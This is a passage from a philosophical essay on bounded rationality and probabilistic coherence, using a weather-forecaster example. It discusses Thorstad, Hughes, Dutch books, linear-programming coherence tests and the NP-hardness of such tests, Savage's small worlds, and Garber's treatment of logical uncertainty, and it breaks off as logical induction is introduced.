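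In support of the second claim, Thorstad cites the philosopher Abelard Podgorski on how long people should be allowed to take to absorb new evidence. An ideal agent absorbs it instantly. A standard for real people could allow them some time, but to decide how much, we would first have to know how a person ought to think the evidence over.

Thorstad gives three reasons for the third claim. Heuristics often produce nearly as good an answer with much less effort, the alternative may be beyond our abilities, and heuristics are sometimes more accurate.

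The fifth claim has a strong and a weak reading. Simon holds the strong reading, on which a belief is as rational as the process that produced it. Incoherent credences can then be perfectly rational, so coherence is no longer a general requirement of rationality. Thorstad adopts the weak reading, on which incoherent credences may still be irrational, but it is misleading to say so without adding that the person could have avoided them only by wasting effort. This reading keeps coherence as a standard for credences and adds a separate standard for thinking.

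### One sample or three

Suppose our forecaster has no instruments. When someone asks her about tomorrow's weather, she recalls a past evening with a similar sky and answers according to what happened the next day. Suppose each memory is a sample that points to the right answer with probability 0.7, independently of the others. If she draws three samples and goes with the majority, she is right when all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), so her chance of being right is 0.784.

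Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If each sample takes time and effort worth 0.05, she should draw one, because one sample nets 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 and three net 0.784 − 0.15 = 0.634. If each sample takes only 0.03, she should draw three, because three net 0.694 and one nets 0.67. The two choices are equally good at 0.042 per sample, because the two extra samples then take 0.084 in time and effort and add 0.084 in expected value.

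| Samples | Chance of a right answer | Net value if a sample costs 0.05 | Net value if a sample costs 0.03 | Chance of contradicting herself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.650 | 0.670 | 42% |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.634 | 0.694 | 34% |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.587 | 0.687 | 27% |

The last column is for the case where someone asks her whether it will rain and later whether it will stay dry, and she draws fresh samples each time. If she draws one sample per question, her answers are consistent when both samples are right (0.49) or both are wrong (0.09). The other 42% of the time, she contradicts herself by saying yes to both questions or no to both. At a cost of 0.05, drawing one sample is still better than drawing three, although someone who drew three would contradict herself less often.

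Thorstad's fifth claim is about this kind of case, but the defence depends on what we take her limits to be. If she remembers that she has just predicted rain, she can answer no to the second question without drawing another sample. That answer is just as likely to be right and never contradicts her first, so by her bounded standard she should be coherent. To excuse the contradiction, we have to add that she has forgotten her first answer, or that noticing the connection would take her more effort than drawing another sample.

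She might also have had a better procedure than either of the two we compared, such as drawing samples until one answer is two ahead of the other. She would then be right with probability 0.49 / 0.58, or about 0.845, and would need about 3.45 samples on average. After subtracting 0.05 per sample, her net score would be about 0.672, compared with 0.65 for one sample. But she would also have to keep count and decide when to stop. If that effort reduces her net score by more than about 0.022 per question, one sample is better again, so a small change in our description of her mind can reverse the verdict.

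In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) find that, under reasonable assumptions about how long each sample takes, making many quick decisions from very few samples may be the best strategy over a long period, even though more samples would improve each decision. Suppose the forecaster needs one second per sample and ten seconds to deliver each answer. She gives about 229 right answers an hour with one sample per question and about 217 with three. If delivering an answer takes 20 seconds, the figures are about 120 and 123, so she does better with three samples.

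Thorstad uses the same idea to explain why people often give an answer about as frequently as it is likely to be true. If the evidence makes it 70% likely that a distant tree is a pine and 30% likely that it is a birch, someone who always says "pine" will be right 70% of the time. Someone who says "pine" 70% of the time and "birch" otherwise will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A person who draws a single sample from her own beliefs will answer in the second way. Her credences of 0.7 and 0.3 are coherent, and her answers vary because she consults them so briefly. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* offers a similar defence of the availability bias, the tendency to overrate events that come easily to mind.

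### What remains of the ideal

Resource-rational analysis drops the assumption of unlimited computing power, but its standard is still to maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes. Andrew Howes and his colleagues, whom Thorstad quotes, define bounded rationality as maximising subjective expected utility within the constraints of one's cognitive architecture and the task.

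Whoever does the calculation also needs coherent probabilities. An analyst might think that the forecaster's single sample is right with probability 0.7 and wrong with probability 0.4. If he uses the first number, one sample nets 0.65. If he instead calculates her chance of being right as 1 − 0.4, it nets only 0.55. Three samples net 0.634 when each is right with probability 0.7, so he could recommend either procedure, depending on which number he used for the single sample. A bounded standard of this type therefore allows the reasoner to be incoherent but relies on her evaluator being coherent. However, only a few of the evaluator's probabilities have to satisfy the axioms, and he need not be logically omniscient.

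Finding the best procedure is harder for chess than for forecasting. For the forecaster, we needed only some arithmetic and the accuracy of her samples, which we could measure by comparing them with the weather. To find the best chess program for a particular laptop with one minute per move, we would have to search through an enormous number of programs and find out how well each one plays. This could easily be more difficult than choosing a good move. Some theories leave this difficulty out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis, Howes and Singh's theory of computational rationality treats the computation needed to run the best program as a limit on the organism, but treats the computation needed to find that program as external to the model.

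One answer is that the reasoner need not do the search herself. *Optimal allocation of finite sampling capacity in accumulator models* (2021) appeals to the idea of an agent whose designer optimises it in advance, so that it need not optimise each decision as it makes it. The paper is about how to divide limited time among options that look alike at first, and its answer is to pick a few and give each an equal share. Someone who could not derive this rule could still follow it easily.

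For people, evolution and learning would have to do the designer's job of finding the best procedure. Perhaps they have, but neither is guaranteed to, so we cannot assume that people's procedures are optimal. In practice it may be wiser just to compare particular procedures. We can know that one sample is better than three, given the time and memory that sampling takes, without knowing whether some third method is better than both. That shows that the forecaster would gain nothing by switching to three samples, but not that she is reasoning as well as she could.

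### Deciding how to decide

If thinking takes time and effort, so does thinking about how to think. Thorstad illustrates this regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year. At first her options are just amounts of money. But she can also choose a method for deciding, such as following a rule of thumb or building a spreadsheet. She can then think about how to choose a method, how to think about that choice, and so on. Each new problem seems to improve on the previous one by including something it left out. But the time and effort needed to solve these problems rise rapidly with each level, and the benefit soon shrinks. If she had to solve them all before she could act rationally, she might never be able to act rationally.

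Some theorists try to solve the whole series at once. They look for a limit to which the problems converge, or prove that beyond a certain level all further deliberation would lead to the same action. They then follow Simon in counting as rational whatever results from the best higher-level choice. Thorstad objects that this forces us to give the same verdict at every level. He uses a familiar puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Their mistake may result from a sensible policy about when to double-check, since checking everything would take far too long. It would still be odd to say there is nothing irrational about the answer or the reasoning that led to it.

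Others lower the standard and ask only that people do well enough. The political theorist Jon Elster suggested that at some level we should just stop deliberating and act. Thorstad agrees that we should stop somewhere, but points out that acting without further thought does not guarantee a satisfactory result. Deciding what is satisfactory may itself take deliberation. A lower standard also permits too much. For example, it lets a homeowner refuse a higher price even when accepting it would involve no extra time, risk or trouble.

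Thorstad's own solution, which he calls level separation, is to judge each level separately. For example, booking a room is rational if no other room has a higher expected utility. Choosing a room by satisficing is rational if no other way of choosing has a higher expected utility, taking into account the time and effort of thinking. The traveller may therefore choose rationally how to search and still make an irrational booking. Thorstad prefers this description to the economist Frank Knight's paradoxical remark that it can be rational to be irrational.

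The regress is less threatening once we separate the levels. Each of the saver's problems can have its own solution, and she doesn't need one that solves them all together. She probably faces only the first few, because people cannot deliberately act on considerations much further up. Even if she could go higher, the right response to the twelfth problem might be to do nothing. She also doesn't have to think about the levels explicitly, since a feeling that her answer may be wrong can be enough to make her check it.

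The same treatment applies to our forecaster if we grant that her time and memory are limited. Drawing one sample may be rational, but when it leads her to say both that it will rain and that it will stay dry, her answers still conflict. We can recognise the conflict without criticising how she thinks. Thorstad does not argue for this extension in detail, since he leaves open how level separation fits with theories that make coherence a requirement of rationality.

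Level separation is less helpful to the saver in deciding what to do than it is to us in evaluating her, because she ought to take the best option at each level but may have no way of telling which that is. Z Quanbeck makes a related objection to Thorstad's later book, *Inquiry under Bounds*, in a discussion that begins with Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*. Quanbeck argues that if rational inquiry has to be the best available, all things considered, then most people are very irrational inquirers, and Thorstad's attempt to vindicate them fails. For example, a person who reads celebrity gossip efficiently could usually learn something more worthwhile. Quanbeck suggests that we recognise several kinds of rationality, so that an inquiry can be rational as a means to true beliefs even if it was not worth undertaking.

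Thorstad replies that this would not make the best option any easier to identify. He grants that the best option is often hard to find when there are many, but says that every maximising theory has this problem. He adds that good options are often easy to identify even when the best is not, and that we could treat rationality as a matter of degree. My fingers can dial the combination of a safe, but that is no help if I don't know the numbers. Similarly, "use the best procedure you can carry out" allows for the limits on what people can do, but not always for the limits on what they can work out. People can therefore often fail to meet a bounded standard too.

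### Hughes on reliable belief

Nick Hughes's *Non-Ideal Epistemic Rationality* divides most existing approaches to the subject into two camps. Non-ideal Bayesians start from the ideal rules for credences and relax or approximate them. Advocates of ecological rationality, such as Gigerenzer, argue that heuristics can produce rational beliefs in the right environment even if those beliefs systematically break the Bayesian rules. Hughes instead builds on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is rational if the person formed it in a way that reliably gets things right.

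Hughes thinks you should have a belief about a question if you can form one reliably. If you can't, you should suspend judgement for that reason. He imagines an ideal thinker called SuperMind, who can effortlessly prove a theorem no human has discovered. SuperMind ought to believe the theorem, but Hughes would only be guessing, so he ought to suspend judgement. Similarly, if the evidence makes the probability of rain in Paris exactly 0.67745, SuperMind should believe it is exactly that. Hughes can reliably say only that it is between 0.5 and 0.8, so he should believe only that. He denies that this makes him less rational than SuperMind, just as someone with poor eyesight is not irrational for declining to say how many fingers an optician is holding up.

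Much depends on what "can" means here. Hughes could perhaps prove the theorem after years of study and with drugs that nobody has invented, so he counts only situations close to the actual one. Even with this restriction, the standard is too demanding. A taxi driver on a busy roundabout could pull over and work out 9 × 12, but surely he may suspend judgement and keep driving. Hughes therefore excludes situations in which the driver stops concentrating on the road. He wants to keep situations in which people believe what they would rather not, because otherwise someone could rationally ignore overwhelming evidence that a friend is a murderer. He admits that he does not know what distinguishes the two kinds of situation, and he proposes to let our judgements about particular cases decide. That weakens the theory as a diagnostic tool, because we cannot use it to settle a dispute about a case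 if we have to judge the case first.

Hughes accepts some surprising consequences. His friend Morris rationally believes "p and q" but suspends judgement on p because he is unable to infer it. Hughes thinks Morris is rational, and suspects that we feel otherwise because we judge Morris by our own abilities, as a community of mathematical geniuses might judge us. Carr thinks that rationality is a matter of convention for limited reasoners, but Hughes uses Morris to argue that it isn't. If you grew up among people like Morris, they might regard your inference from "p and q" to p as a kind of magic, but they would be wrong to call it irrational.

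He is less forgiving towards people who form beliefs unreliably, even if they can't help it. Someone whose brain makes her overrate all evidence for her existing opinions is still irrational when she holds the beliefs that result. This view accounts for somatoparaphrenia better than Thorstad's appeal to cognitive architecture does, because a permanent brain lesion might excuse a person for failing to believe that her arm is her own, but not for believing that it is someone else's.

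Hughes and the resource-rational theorists can disagree about the same procedure. Hughes does not say how reliable a method must be, but suppose the threshold is 0.75. Then the forecaster's one-sample beliefs are irrational and her three-sample beliefs are rational, whether the penalty per sample is 0.03 or 0.05. At the higher penalty, one sample is still better than three under resource-rational analysis. The disagreement is partly about the goal, since Hughes is asking what the forecaster should believe, while resource-rational analysis is about how she should use her effort.

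He also confines his theory to belief, disbelief and suspension of judgement, though he hopes to extend it to credences. The extension would need another measure of success, because a credence of 0.6 in rain is not simply right or wrong. If he chose the Brier score, the forecaster's credences of 0.6 and 0.6 would count against her, because the more accurate 0.5 and 0.5 are well within her abilities.

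## Testing a handful of judgments for incoherence

Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain are incoherent because they add up to 1.2 rather than 1. Other conflicts between judgments are harder to see. In *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) repeat a question from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson: if A has probability 0.8 and B has probability 0.3, can "A or B" have probability 0.6? The answer is no, because "A or B" cannot be less likely than A. For example, rain or a strong wind tomorrow must be at least as likely as rain. A forecaster might notice this without help, but there is also a procedure that can test any finite list of judgments for incoherence.

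### From judgments to cases

The tester first writes down the credences and the logical relations between the propositions, then lists the cases, which are the combinations of truth and falsity that those relations allow. Three propositions have eight cases if they are logically unrelated and fewer otherwise. Mundici (2021), in *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates*, takes the propositions that Brazil, Spain and France will win the next World Cup. Only one team can win, which rules out four of the eight combinations and leaves four cases: one for each of these teams and one in which another team wins. Rain, wind and "rain or wind" also have four cases: both, rain only, wind only and neither.

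The final step is to look for a weight for each case. The weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, and for each judgment, the weights of the cases in which the proposition is true must sum to the credence. Such weights form a probability distribution, and the judgments are coherent if and only if at least one such distribution exists. In Nilsson's example, the weights of "both" and "rain only" must sum to 0.8, but the weights of those two and "wind only" must sum to 0.6. "Wind only" would therefore need a weight of −0.2, so no distribution fits. For longer lists of judgments, a computer can search by linear programming, a standard method for solving equations and inequalities in which the unknowns are only multiplied by constants and added up.

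If the search fails, there is always a Dutch book. To prove this, Mundici draws up a table with a row for each case and a column for each judgment. Each entry is the credence minus the truth value, which is what the forecaster gains or loses in that case by selling one ticket at her own price. By a theorem of the mathematician Paul Gordan, there are either numbers of tickets (negative for tickets she buys) that make every row add up to a loss, or weights for the rows that make every column average zero, but not both. The numbers of tickets would be a Dutch book. The weights would be a probability distribution that fits, because a column averages zero exactly when the credence equals the total weight of the cases in which the proposition is true.

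In linear programming, looking for the tickets is called the "dual" of looking for the weights, and standard software that fails to find the weights can return the tickets instead. In Nilsson's example, the bookmaker sells the forecaster a ticket on rain for 0.80 and buys a ticket on "rain or wind" from her for 0.60.

| Case | Her result on the rain ticket | Her result on the "rain or wind" ticket | Total |
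|---|---|---|---|
| Both | +0.20 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| Rain only | +0.20 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| Wind only | −0.80 | −0.40 | −1.20 |
| Neither | −0.80 | +0.60 | −0.20 |

Her credence of 0.3 in wind plays no part in the bets. Whatever she thought about wind, her other two credences would still conflict.

### Extending a coherent set

Suppose the forecaster has credences of 0.8 in rain and 0.3 in wind, and has not yet thought about "rain or wind". She can coherently give it any credence from 0.8 to 1. De Finetti proved a general result of this kind, which he called the fundamental theorem of probability. As Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011) state it in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, if the existing credences are coherent, the coherent credences for a further proposition form a non-empty closed interval. When there are finitely many cases, this is because a new proposition at most splits some of them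 in two, and the forecaster can divide the weight of each split case between its parts however she likes.

The ends of the interval are the smallest and largest total weights that the cases in which the new proposition is true could have. In *The fundamental theorem of prevision*, Lad, Dickey and Rahman find these values by linear programming, and also let a person state bounds or orderings instead of exact numbers.

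Walley, Pelessoni and Vicig, in *Direct Algorithms for Checking Coherence and Making Inferences from Conditional Probability Assessments*, trace the problem to George Boole, who posed it in 1854. They illustrate it with three football teams, X, Y and Z, that play each other once, with two points for a win and one for a draw. The three matches have 27 possible combinations of results, and someone has given a credence to each. The combinations in which X finishes first outright have a total credence of 0.325. X ties for first in others with a total credence of 0.205, and goals scored or a random draw then decides the winner. The credence that X wins can therefore be anything from 0.325 to 0.53. Walley and colleagues then add rough opinions about how the tie-breaks would go, which narrow the range to between about 0.40 and 0.49.

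A reasoner can therefore take up questions one at a time. If her answers so far are coherent, she can answer any new question coherently without revising them. An evaluator who finds a few of her judgments coherent does not have to construct a complete, coherent set of opinions that includes them, because the theorem guarantees that one exists.

### Three villages and one storm

The forecaster now expects a small thunderstorm that might hit any of three villages, Aston, Barford and Cropton. For each village, her credence that the storm will hit it is 0.5. Because the storm is small, for each pair of villages her credence that it will hit both is 0.

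Checking the villages two at a time would miss the incoherence. Her three judgments about Aston and Barford are coherent, because they fit a distribution that gives 0.5 to "only Aston" and 0.5 to "only Barford". The same is true of the other pairs. But the probability that at least one village is hit cannot be less than the sum of the three single probabilities minus the sum of the three pair probabilities. Here that is 1.5 − 0 = 1.5, which is impossible because no probability can exceed 1.

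To exploit this, the bookmaker sells her a ticket on each village for 0.50, so she pays 1.50 in total. She also gives him a free ticket on each pair of villages, which pays him 1 if the storm hits both. She considers zero a fair price for these tickets because her credence that the storm will hit both villages in any pair is 0.

| Villages hit | She collects | She owes on the pairs | Net result after paying 1.50 |
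|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −1.50 |
| One | 1 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Two | 2 | 1 | −0.50 |
| Three | 3 | 3 | −1.50 |

She loses at least 0.50 whatever the storm does. The bookmaker needs the tickets on pairs because it is logically possible for a storm to hit two villages, and without those tickets she would gain 0.50 if that happened.

Checking larger groups of judgments would not have revealed the problem either, because any five of the six are coherent. If we leave out her credence about Aston and Barford together, the other five fit a distribution that gives 0.5 to "Aston and Barford but not Cropton" and 0.5 to "only Cropton". If we leave out her credence in Cropton instead, the rest fit a distribution in which the storm never goes there. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, call such a set a minimal inconsistent set, meaning that it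 is incoherent but removing any member makes it coherent. We therefore cannot tell from the test which of the six judgments is mistaken.

### What a local check proves

A local check tests a few judgments and ignores the reasoner's other beliefs. If the forecaster's six judgments about the storm fail this check, her beliefs as a whole are incoherent, because any probability distribution that fitted all her credences would also fit these six. The bookmaker can also offer her the same six bets without knowing anything else about her.

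Finding that a handful of judgments is coherent proves much less. The forecaster's credences of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain might be coherent while her credences about the villages are not. De Finetti's theorem guarantees that she could fill in her other opinions coherently, but the opinions she already holds may not fit. For example, her five judgments that leave out Aston and Barford together are coherent, but they require a credence of 0.5 in both villages being hit, and hers is 0. They require 0.5 because they give the storm a probability of 0.5 of hitting Cropton, in which case it spares the other two villages, so Aston and Barford must both be hit whenever Cropton is spared.

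To detect an incoherence, an evaluator needs the rules of probability and the correct logical relations. Suppose a football fan has a credence of 0.5 that Brazil will win the World Cup, 0.5 that Spain will and 0.5 that France will. These credences are incoherent because only one team can win. An evaluator who did not know this would treat all eight combinations of winning and not winning as possible and find the credences coherent, for instance by assigning 0.5 to all three teams winning and 0.5 to none winning. Sometimes the reasoner does not know the logical relations either, as mathematicians before Lagrange did not know whether the four-square theorem was true.

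When judgments are incoherent, the distribution we search for does not exist, and the bets alone prove the failure. This answers a defender of the ideal who might object that the distribution is itself an ideal agent in miniature, since its weights are exact and obey the axioms. Walley and colleagues search for losing bets from the start, without introducing unknown probabilities, and describe this direct method as simpler than the usual one in both theory and computation. Even when a distribution does exist, it covers only the propositions on the list and doesn't specify how to learn from evidence.

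The forecaster's own credences need not be exact either. De Bona and Finger allow ranges, as do Walley and colleagues. If she puts rain between 0.5 and 0.6, and no rain between 0.45 and 0.55, she passes, because 0.5 for each fits both ranges and sums to 1. If her ranges are 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.6, she fails, because even the lowest values sum to 1.1.

De Finetti and Savage objected to ranges of credence in 1962 with an example that Vicig and Seidenfeld retell. A shop sells 100 tickets on an event, priced at 1, 2 and so on up to 100 euros, and 100 tickets against it at the same prices. Each winning ticket pays 100 euros. Someone with a credence of 0.63 buys the first 63 tickets on the event and the first 37 against it. Someone with a range of 0.53 to 0.73 buys only tickets that look worthwhile at every credence in her range, which are the first 53 on the event and the first 27 against it.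 She ends up 90 euros worse off than the first buyer whether or not the event happens.

Vicig and Seidenfeld reject the assumption that she must choose in this short-sighted way. She could consider the 20 tickets she left behind as a package. Together they cost 910 euros, and the ten that will win pay a total of 1,000 euros. She doesn't need an exact credence to see that the package guarantees a profit of 90 euros.

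### How hard the test can be

With n unrelated propositions there are 2ⁿ cases, which is 1,024 for ten propositions, more than a billion for thirty, and the 1.4 × 10⁴² of Cherniak's calculation for 140. Some methods avoid listing every case, but Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but a method that always found solutions quickly would also quickly solve many other problems that seem to need very long searches. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

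Their proof uses the problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. A school faces the same problem if it has three days for exams and must put any two exams that share a student on different days. We can turn this into a question about coherence as follows:

1. For each exam, assign a credence of 1/3 to its being on Monday, 1/3 to Tuesday and 1/3 to Wednesday.
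2. Assign a credence of 1 to the claim that the exam is not on both Monday and Tuesday, and likewise for the other pairs of days.
3. For any two exams that share a student, assign a credence of 1 to their not both being on Monday, and likewise for Tuesday and Wednesday.

Each exam is on at most one day, and the credences of 1/3 for its three possible days add up to 1. So every case with a positive weight is a workable timetable, with each exam on exactly one day and clashing exams on different days. Conversely, rotating the days of any workable timetable gives two more, and a weight of 1/3 on each of the three fits all the credences. The credences are therefore coherent exactly when a workable timetable exists. Each judgment involves at most two propositions, so the problem is hard even when every judgment is simple.

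An ideal agent would know the answer immediately, but the head teacher would have to solve the timetable to find out what the agent would say.

Many sets of judgments are easier to test. Georgakopoulos and colleagues give a reasonably fast method for judgments that involve at most two propositions each, provided the links between propositions never form a loop. The forecaster's judgments do form a loop, linking Aston to Barford, Barford to Cropton and Cropton back to Aston. Without a loop, and with a credence for each village, checking the pairs would have been enough. We could start with a distribution that fits the first pair and add the other villages one at a time, using only each new village's link to one already included. For larger problems, De Bona and Finger point to methods that begin with a few cases and add others only when they are useful. Programs using these methods can handle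 thousands of probabilities.

Coherence can also be easier to prove to another person than incoherence. Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that if m judgments are coherent, some distribution that fits them gives positive weight to at most m + 1 cases. Someone who has found such a distribution for 100 judgments can prove that they are coherent by writing it down, which takes at most 101 cases. A set of losing bets can prove that judgments are incoherent, but checking that the bets lose in every case may require a very long search. The search is short when the conflict lies within a few judgments, as with the storm. Local checks are therefore most useful for the incoherence that is easiest to prove, and may miss conflicts that run through hundreds of judgments.

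### Savage's small worlds

Whoever lists the cases also has to decide how finely to describe them. This worried the statistician Leonard Savage, whose *Foundations of Statistics* (1954) set out axioms for choosing by expected utility. *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), in which Savage's son discusses the approach, quotes the two proverbs Savage used to explain it. "Look before you leap" stands for planning everything in advance, and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" for the opposite. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, such planning is always possible in a small world, but in a large world some decisions have to wait until they arise. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) points out that Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world, though many modern Bayesians treat it as the rational way to make any choice.

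Suppose the forecaster is planning a party. Holding it outdoors is worth 10 to her if the day is dry and 0 if it rains, while holding it indoors is worth 6 either way. Her credence in a dry day is 0.7, so the expected utility of an outdoor party is 7, and she chooses to hold it outdoors. Then she considers wind. An outdoor party would still be worth 10 on a dry, calm day, in which her credence is 0.4, but only 2 on a dry, windy day, in which her credence is 0.3. The expected utility of an outdoor party is now 4 + 0.6 = 4.6, so she should hold it indoors. Her credence in a dry day has not changed, and her credences were coherent throughout.

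Her mistake was to value a dry party at 10. She should have used the average over calm and windy days, about 6.6, which would have given the same answer as the finer description. But she could not have calculated this average without considering wind, and other details, such as wasps and noisy neighbours, could matter too. Only a reasoner who could consider every relevant detail at once could be sure that no further detail would change the decision.

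Coherence depends less on how finely we describe the cases. Splitting a case cannot make coherent credences incoherent, because the forecaster can divide the case's weight between its parts. It cannot make incoherent credences coherent either, because if some distribution fitted the finer cases, we could add its weights together to get one that fitted the coarser cases. An evaluator can therefore use a coarse list to test the forecaster's credences in rain and wind, even though the forecaster could not safely use it to plan her party.

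The evaluator does have to include every case, however coarsely. Savage made a smaller world from a larger one by neglecting some distinctions between states, not by leaving states out. If a fan gives a credence of 0.4 to a home win and 0.4 to an away win, an evaluator who forgets that matches can end in a draw will wrongly call her incoherent. If the fan herself forgot about draws and started with 0.5 and 0.5, she will have to revise both numbers when she remembers. In *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, Dietrich (2016) uses six axioms to derive a rule that people should keep the ratios between the probabilities of unaffected events the same. Under this rule, if she gives 0.2 to a draw, she should lower the other two credences to 0.4 each.

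A different problem arises if the evaluator has to infer credences from a person's choices. Suppose a pound will be worth $1 if it rains and $2 if it stays dry. Someone who values money by what it is worth in pounds is indifferent between winning £1 if it rains and £1 if it stays dry, which suggests credences of 0.5 and 0.5. But she will value $1 if it rains twice as much as $1 if it stays dry, so an observer who sees only dollar bets will infer 2/3 and 1/3. Both pairs are coherent, so testing for incoherence does not show which pair is hers.

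### Where the rules get their authority

The ideal theorist can accept all of this and still ask why the forecaster should care whether her numbers fit a distribution. A computer program can apply the rules of probability without showing why they are good rules for people. Something has to justify them, and the founders of the theory often appealed to an idealised reasoner. Gaifman and Liu's *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* describes the preferences in Savage's system as those of an idealised rational agent. De Finetti wrote in 1931 that he replaced his own "vague, elusive mood" with that of a fictitious agent who is certain of the degrees of its beliefs. He and Savage later agreed that nobody is willing to accept all the bets the theory requires. According to Vicig and Seidenfeld, they thought that a real person is committed to behaving as the theory says in hypothetical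 circumstances in which she has thought about the problem adequately.

Walley and colleagues describe a conflict between credences that involves no sure loss. Suppose the forecaster's credence in rain, given that the barometer falls, is 0.6, and her credence in no rain, given that it falls, is 0.5. A bookmaker can sell her both tickets and agree to refund her if the barometer does not fall. She then loses 0.10 if it falls and nothing if it does not. Walley and colleagues call the two numbers "obviously inconsistent", and they use a stricter test that forbids any set of bets that loses whenever at least one of them takes effect. They could see that the sure-loss test was too weak only because they already had some idea of what consistency requires. This supports the ideal theorist's claim that the rules do not get their authority from the sure loss alone.

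The authority need not come from an agent with unlimited computing power. De Finetti's fictitious agent is exact about its own degrees of belief, which is a much smaller idealisation than being certain of every theorem. His definition of coherence, in Mundici's translation, also concerns bets on events "among those he has considered". In the storm case, this agent has exact credences in six propositions and understands how they are related.

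## Judging beliefs about logic and mathematics that nobody can work out in time

De Finetti's agent understands how its six propositions about the storm are related. In mathematics, finding out how propositions are related may be the whole problem. For example, the definition of pi determines its 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit, so an ideal agent would be certain of that digit. A sensible mathematician, who has no way of working it out, gives each of the ten possible values a credence of 0.1.

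The mathematician is incoherent by the axioms as philosophers usually state them. Suppose the digit is 7. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction* (2016) that this kind of fact follows from 1 + 1 = 2, since a provable claim follows from anything. A coherent reasoner is at least as confident of a claim as of anything that entails it, so the mathematician ought to be as sure that the digit is 7 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. A bookmaker who knew the digit could buy a ticket from her for 0.10 that pays 1 if the digit is 7.

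To do this, the bookmaker has to know something that the mathematician does not. Suppose a colleague gives each value a credence of 0.2, so that her credences sum to 2. A bookmaker with no idea what the digit is can sell the colleague all ten tickets for 2 and pay out only 1. Whatever the digit is, the colleague's Brier score is 0.8² + 9 × 0.2² = 1.00, while the mathematician's is 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.90. The linear-programming test detects the colleague's incoherence if we list the ten values as ten cases, even though nine of them are mathematically impossible.

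Whether the mathematician fails therefore depends on which cases we list. Both women fail if we list only the case that mathematics allows, but only the colleague fails if we list the ten that neither of them can rule out.

### Coherence relative to what someone knows

Ian Hacking proposed a standard of the second kind in his 1967 paper "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability". On his view, we should judge a person's credences against the cases that are possible as far as she knows. She has to be certain of a logical truth only if she knows that it is one. The mathematician meets this standard because, as far as she knows, the digit could have any value.

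This works only if people can know some things without knowing everything that follows from them. The mathematician knows the definition of pi and the rules of arithmetic, and the digit follows from them. Hacking held that someone can know a premise, and know that it implies a conclusion, without knowing the conclusion, because she has never put the two together. That is plausible, but it can make the standard hard to apply. If the colleague has somehow never put together the facts that show the ten values are incompatible, her credences of 0.2 may be coherent given what she knows. To find out, we would have to investigate what she knows as well as add up her credences.

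Garrabrant and colleagues object instead that relaxing the axioms until someone finds a proof does not settle what a reasoner should believe before then. A mathematician who assigns probability 0.91 to the digit being 9 and 0.01 to each other value passes Hacking's test, but we would want to know why she is so confident. However, coherence leaves just as much freedom in beliefs about the weather. The objection shows that good reasoning requires more than coherence, which Hacking could accept.

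### Learning that a theory implies a fact

Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, rejects making coherence relative to a person's logical knowledge because he thinks this yields too little mathematical structure and brings the disputed notion of knowledge into the theory. He still wants to allow uncertainty about logic and mathematics, because he thinks not knowing the smallest prime above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

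Garber's main example comes from the philosopher Clark Glymour. Astronomers had known for over half a century that the point where Mercury passes closest to the sun shifts in a way they could not fully explain. In 1915, Einstein argued for his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained the shift. Conditionalization seems unable to account for how the shift supported the theory, because Einstein was already certain of the shift, and conditionalizing on something already certain changes nothing. Garber answers that Einstein did learn something new, which was that his theory implied the shift. An ideal agent could not have discovered this, because it would have known what the theory implied as soon as it considered the theory.

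Garber therefore treats "the theory implies the shift" as a single sentence that can be true or false, like "it will rain". He uses only the few sentences that matter to the problem, and compares the result to a hand-held calculator. Suppose a physicist who is certain of the shift has these credences:

| | Theory implies the shift | Theory does not imply it |
|---|---|---|
| Theory is true | 0.15 | 0.05 |
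| Theory is false | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Her credence in the theory is 0.20. When she discovers that the theory implies the shift, she drops the right-hand column, and her credence in the theory rises to 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375.

Garber adds one rule to give "implies" a meaning. A person's credence in "A, and A implies B" must equal her credence in "A, and B, and A implies B". He proves that someone can obey this rule and the axioms while being uncertain about every claim of implication, except the claim that a tautology implies a contradiction. If she instead breaks the rule, with a credence of 0.15 in its first sentence and 0.10 in its second, a bookmaker can sell her a ticket on the first and buy one from her on the second. The tickets pay the same in every case the rule allows, so she loses 0.05.

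The physicist's numbers show how Einstein could have become more confident, but they don't give a reason why he should have. If we change the top row to 0.05 and 0.15 and the bottom row to 0.35 and 0.45, she still starts with a credence of 0.20 in the theory and still obeys Garber's rule. But the same discovery lowers her credence to 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125.

Garber's standard is also more demanding than it looks. His reasoner does not have to know what theories imply, but must still be certain of every sentence built with "and", "or" and "not" that is true however we assign truth and falsity to its parts. This is easy with four cases, but 140 unrelated sentences again produce Cherniak's 1.4 × 10⁴² cases.

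He rejects the looser view that coherence is only a goal people should move toward as they learn more logic. He argues that we could then say very little about a rational person's credences at any particular time.

### Credences as prices in a market

Garrabrant and colleagues, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed a precise version of this looser approach. They judge a whole history of credences by whether anyone with limited computing power could keep making money from it. The setting is an imaginary market:

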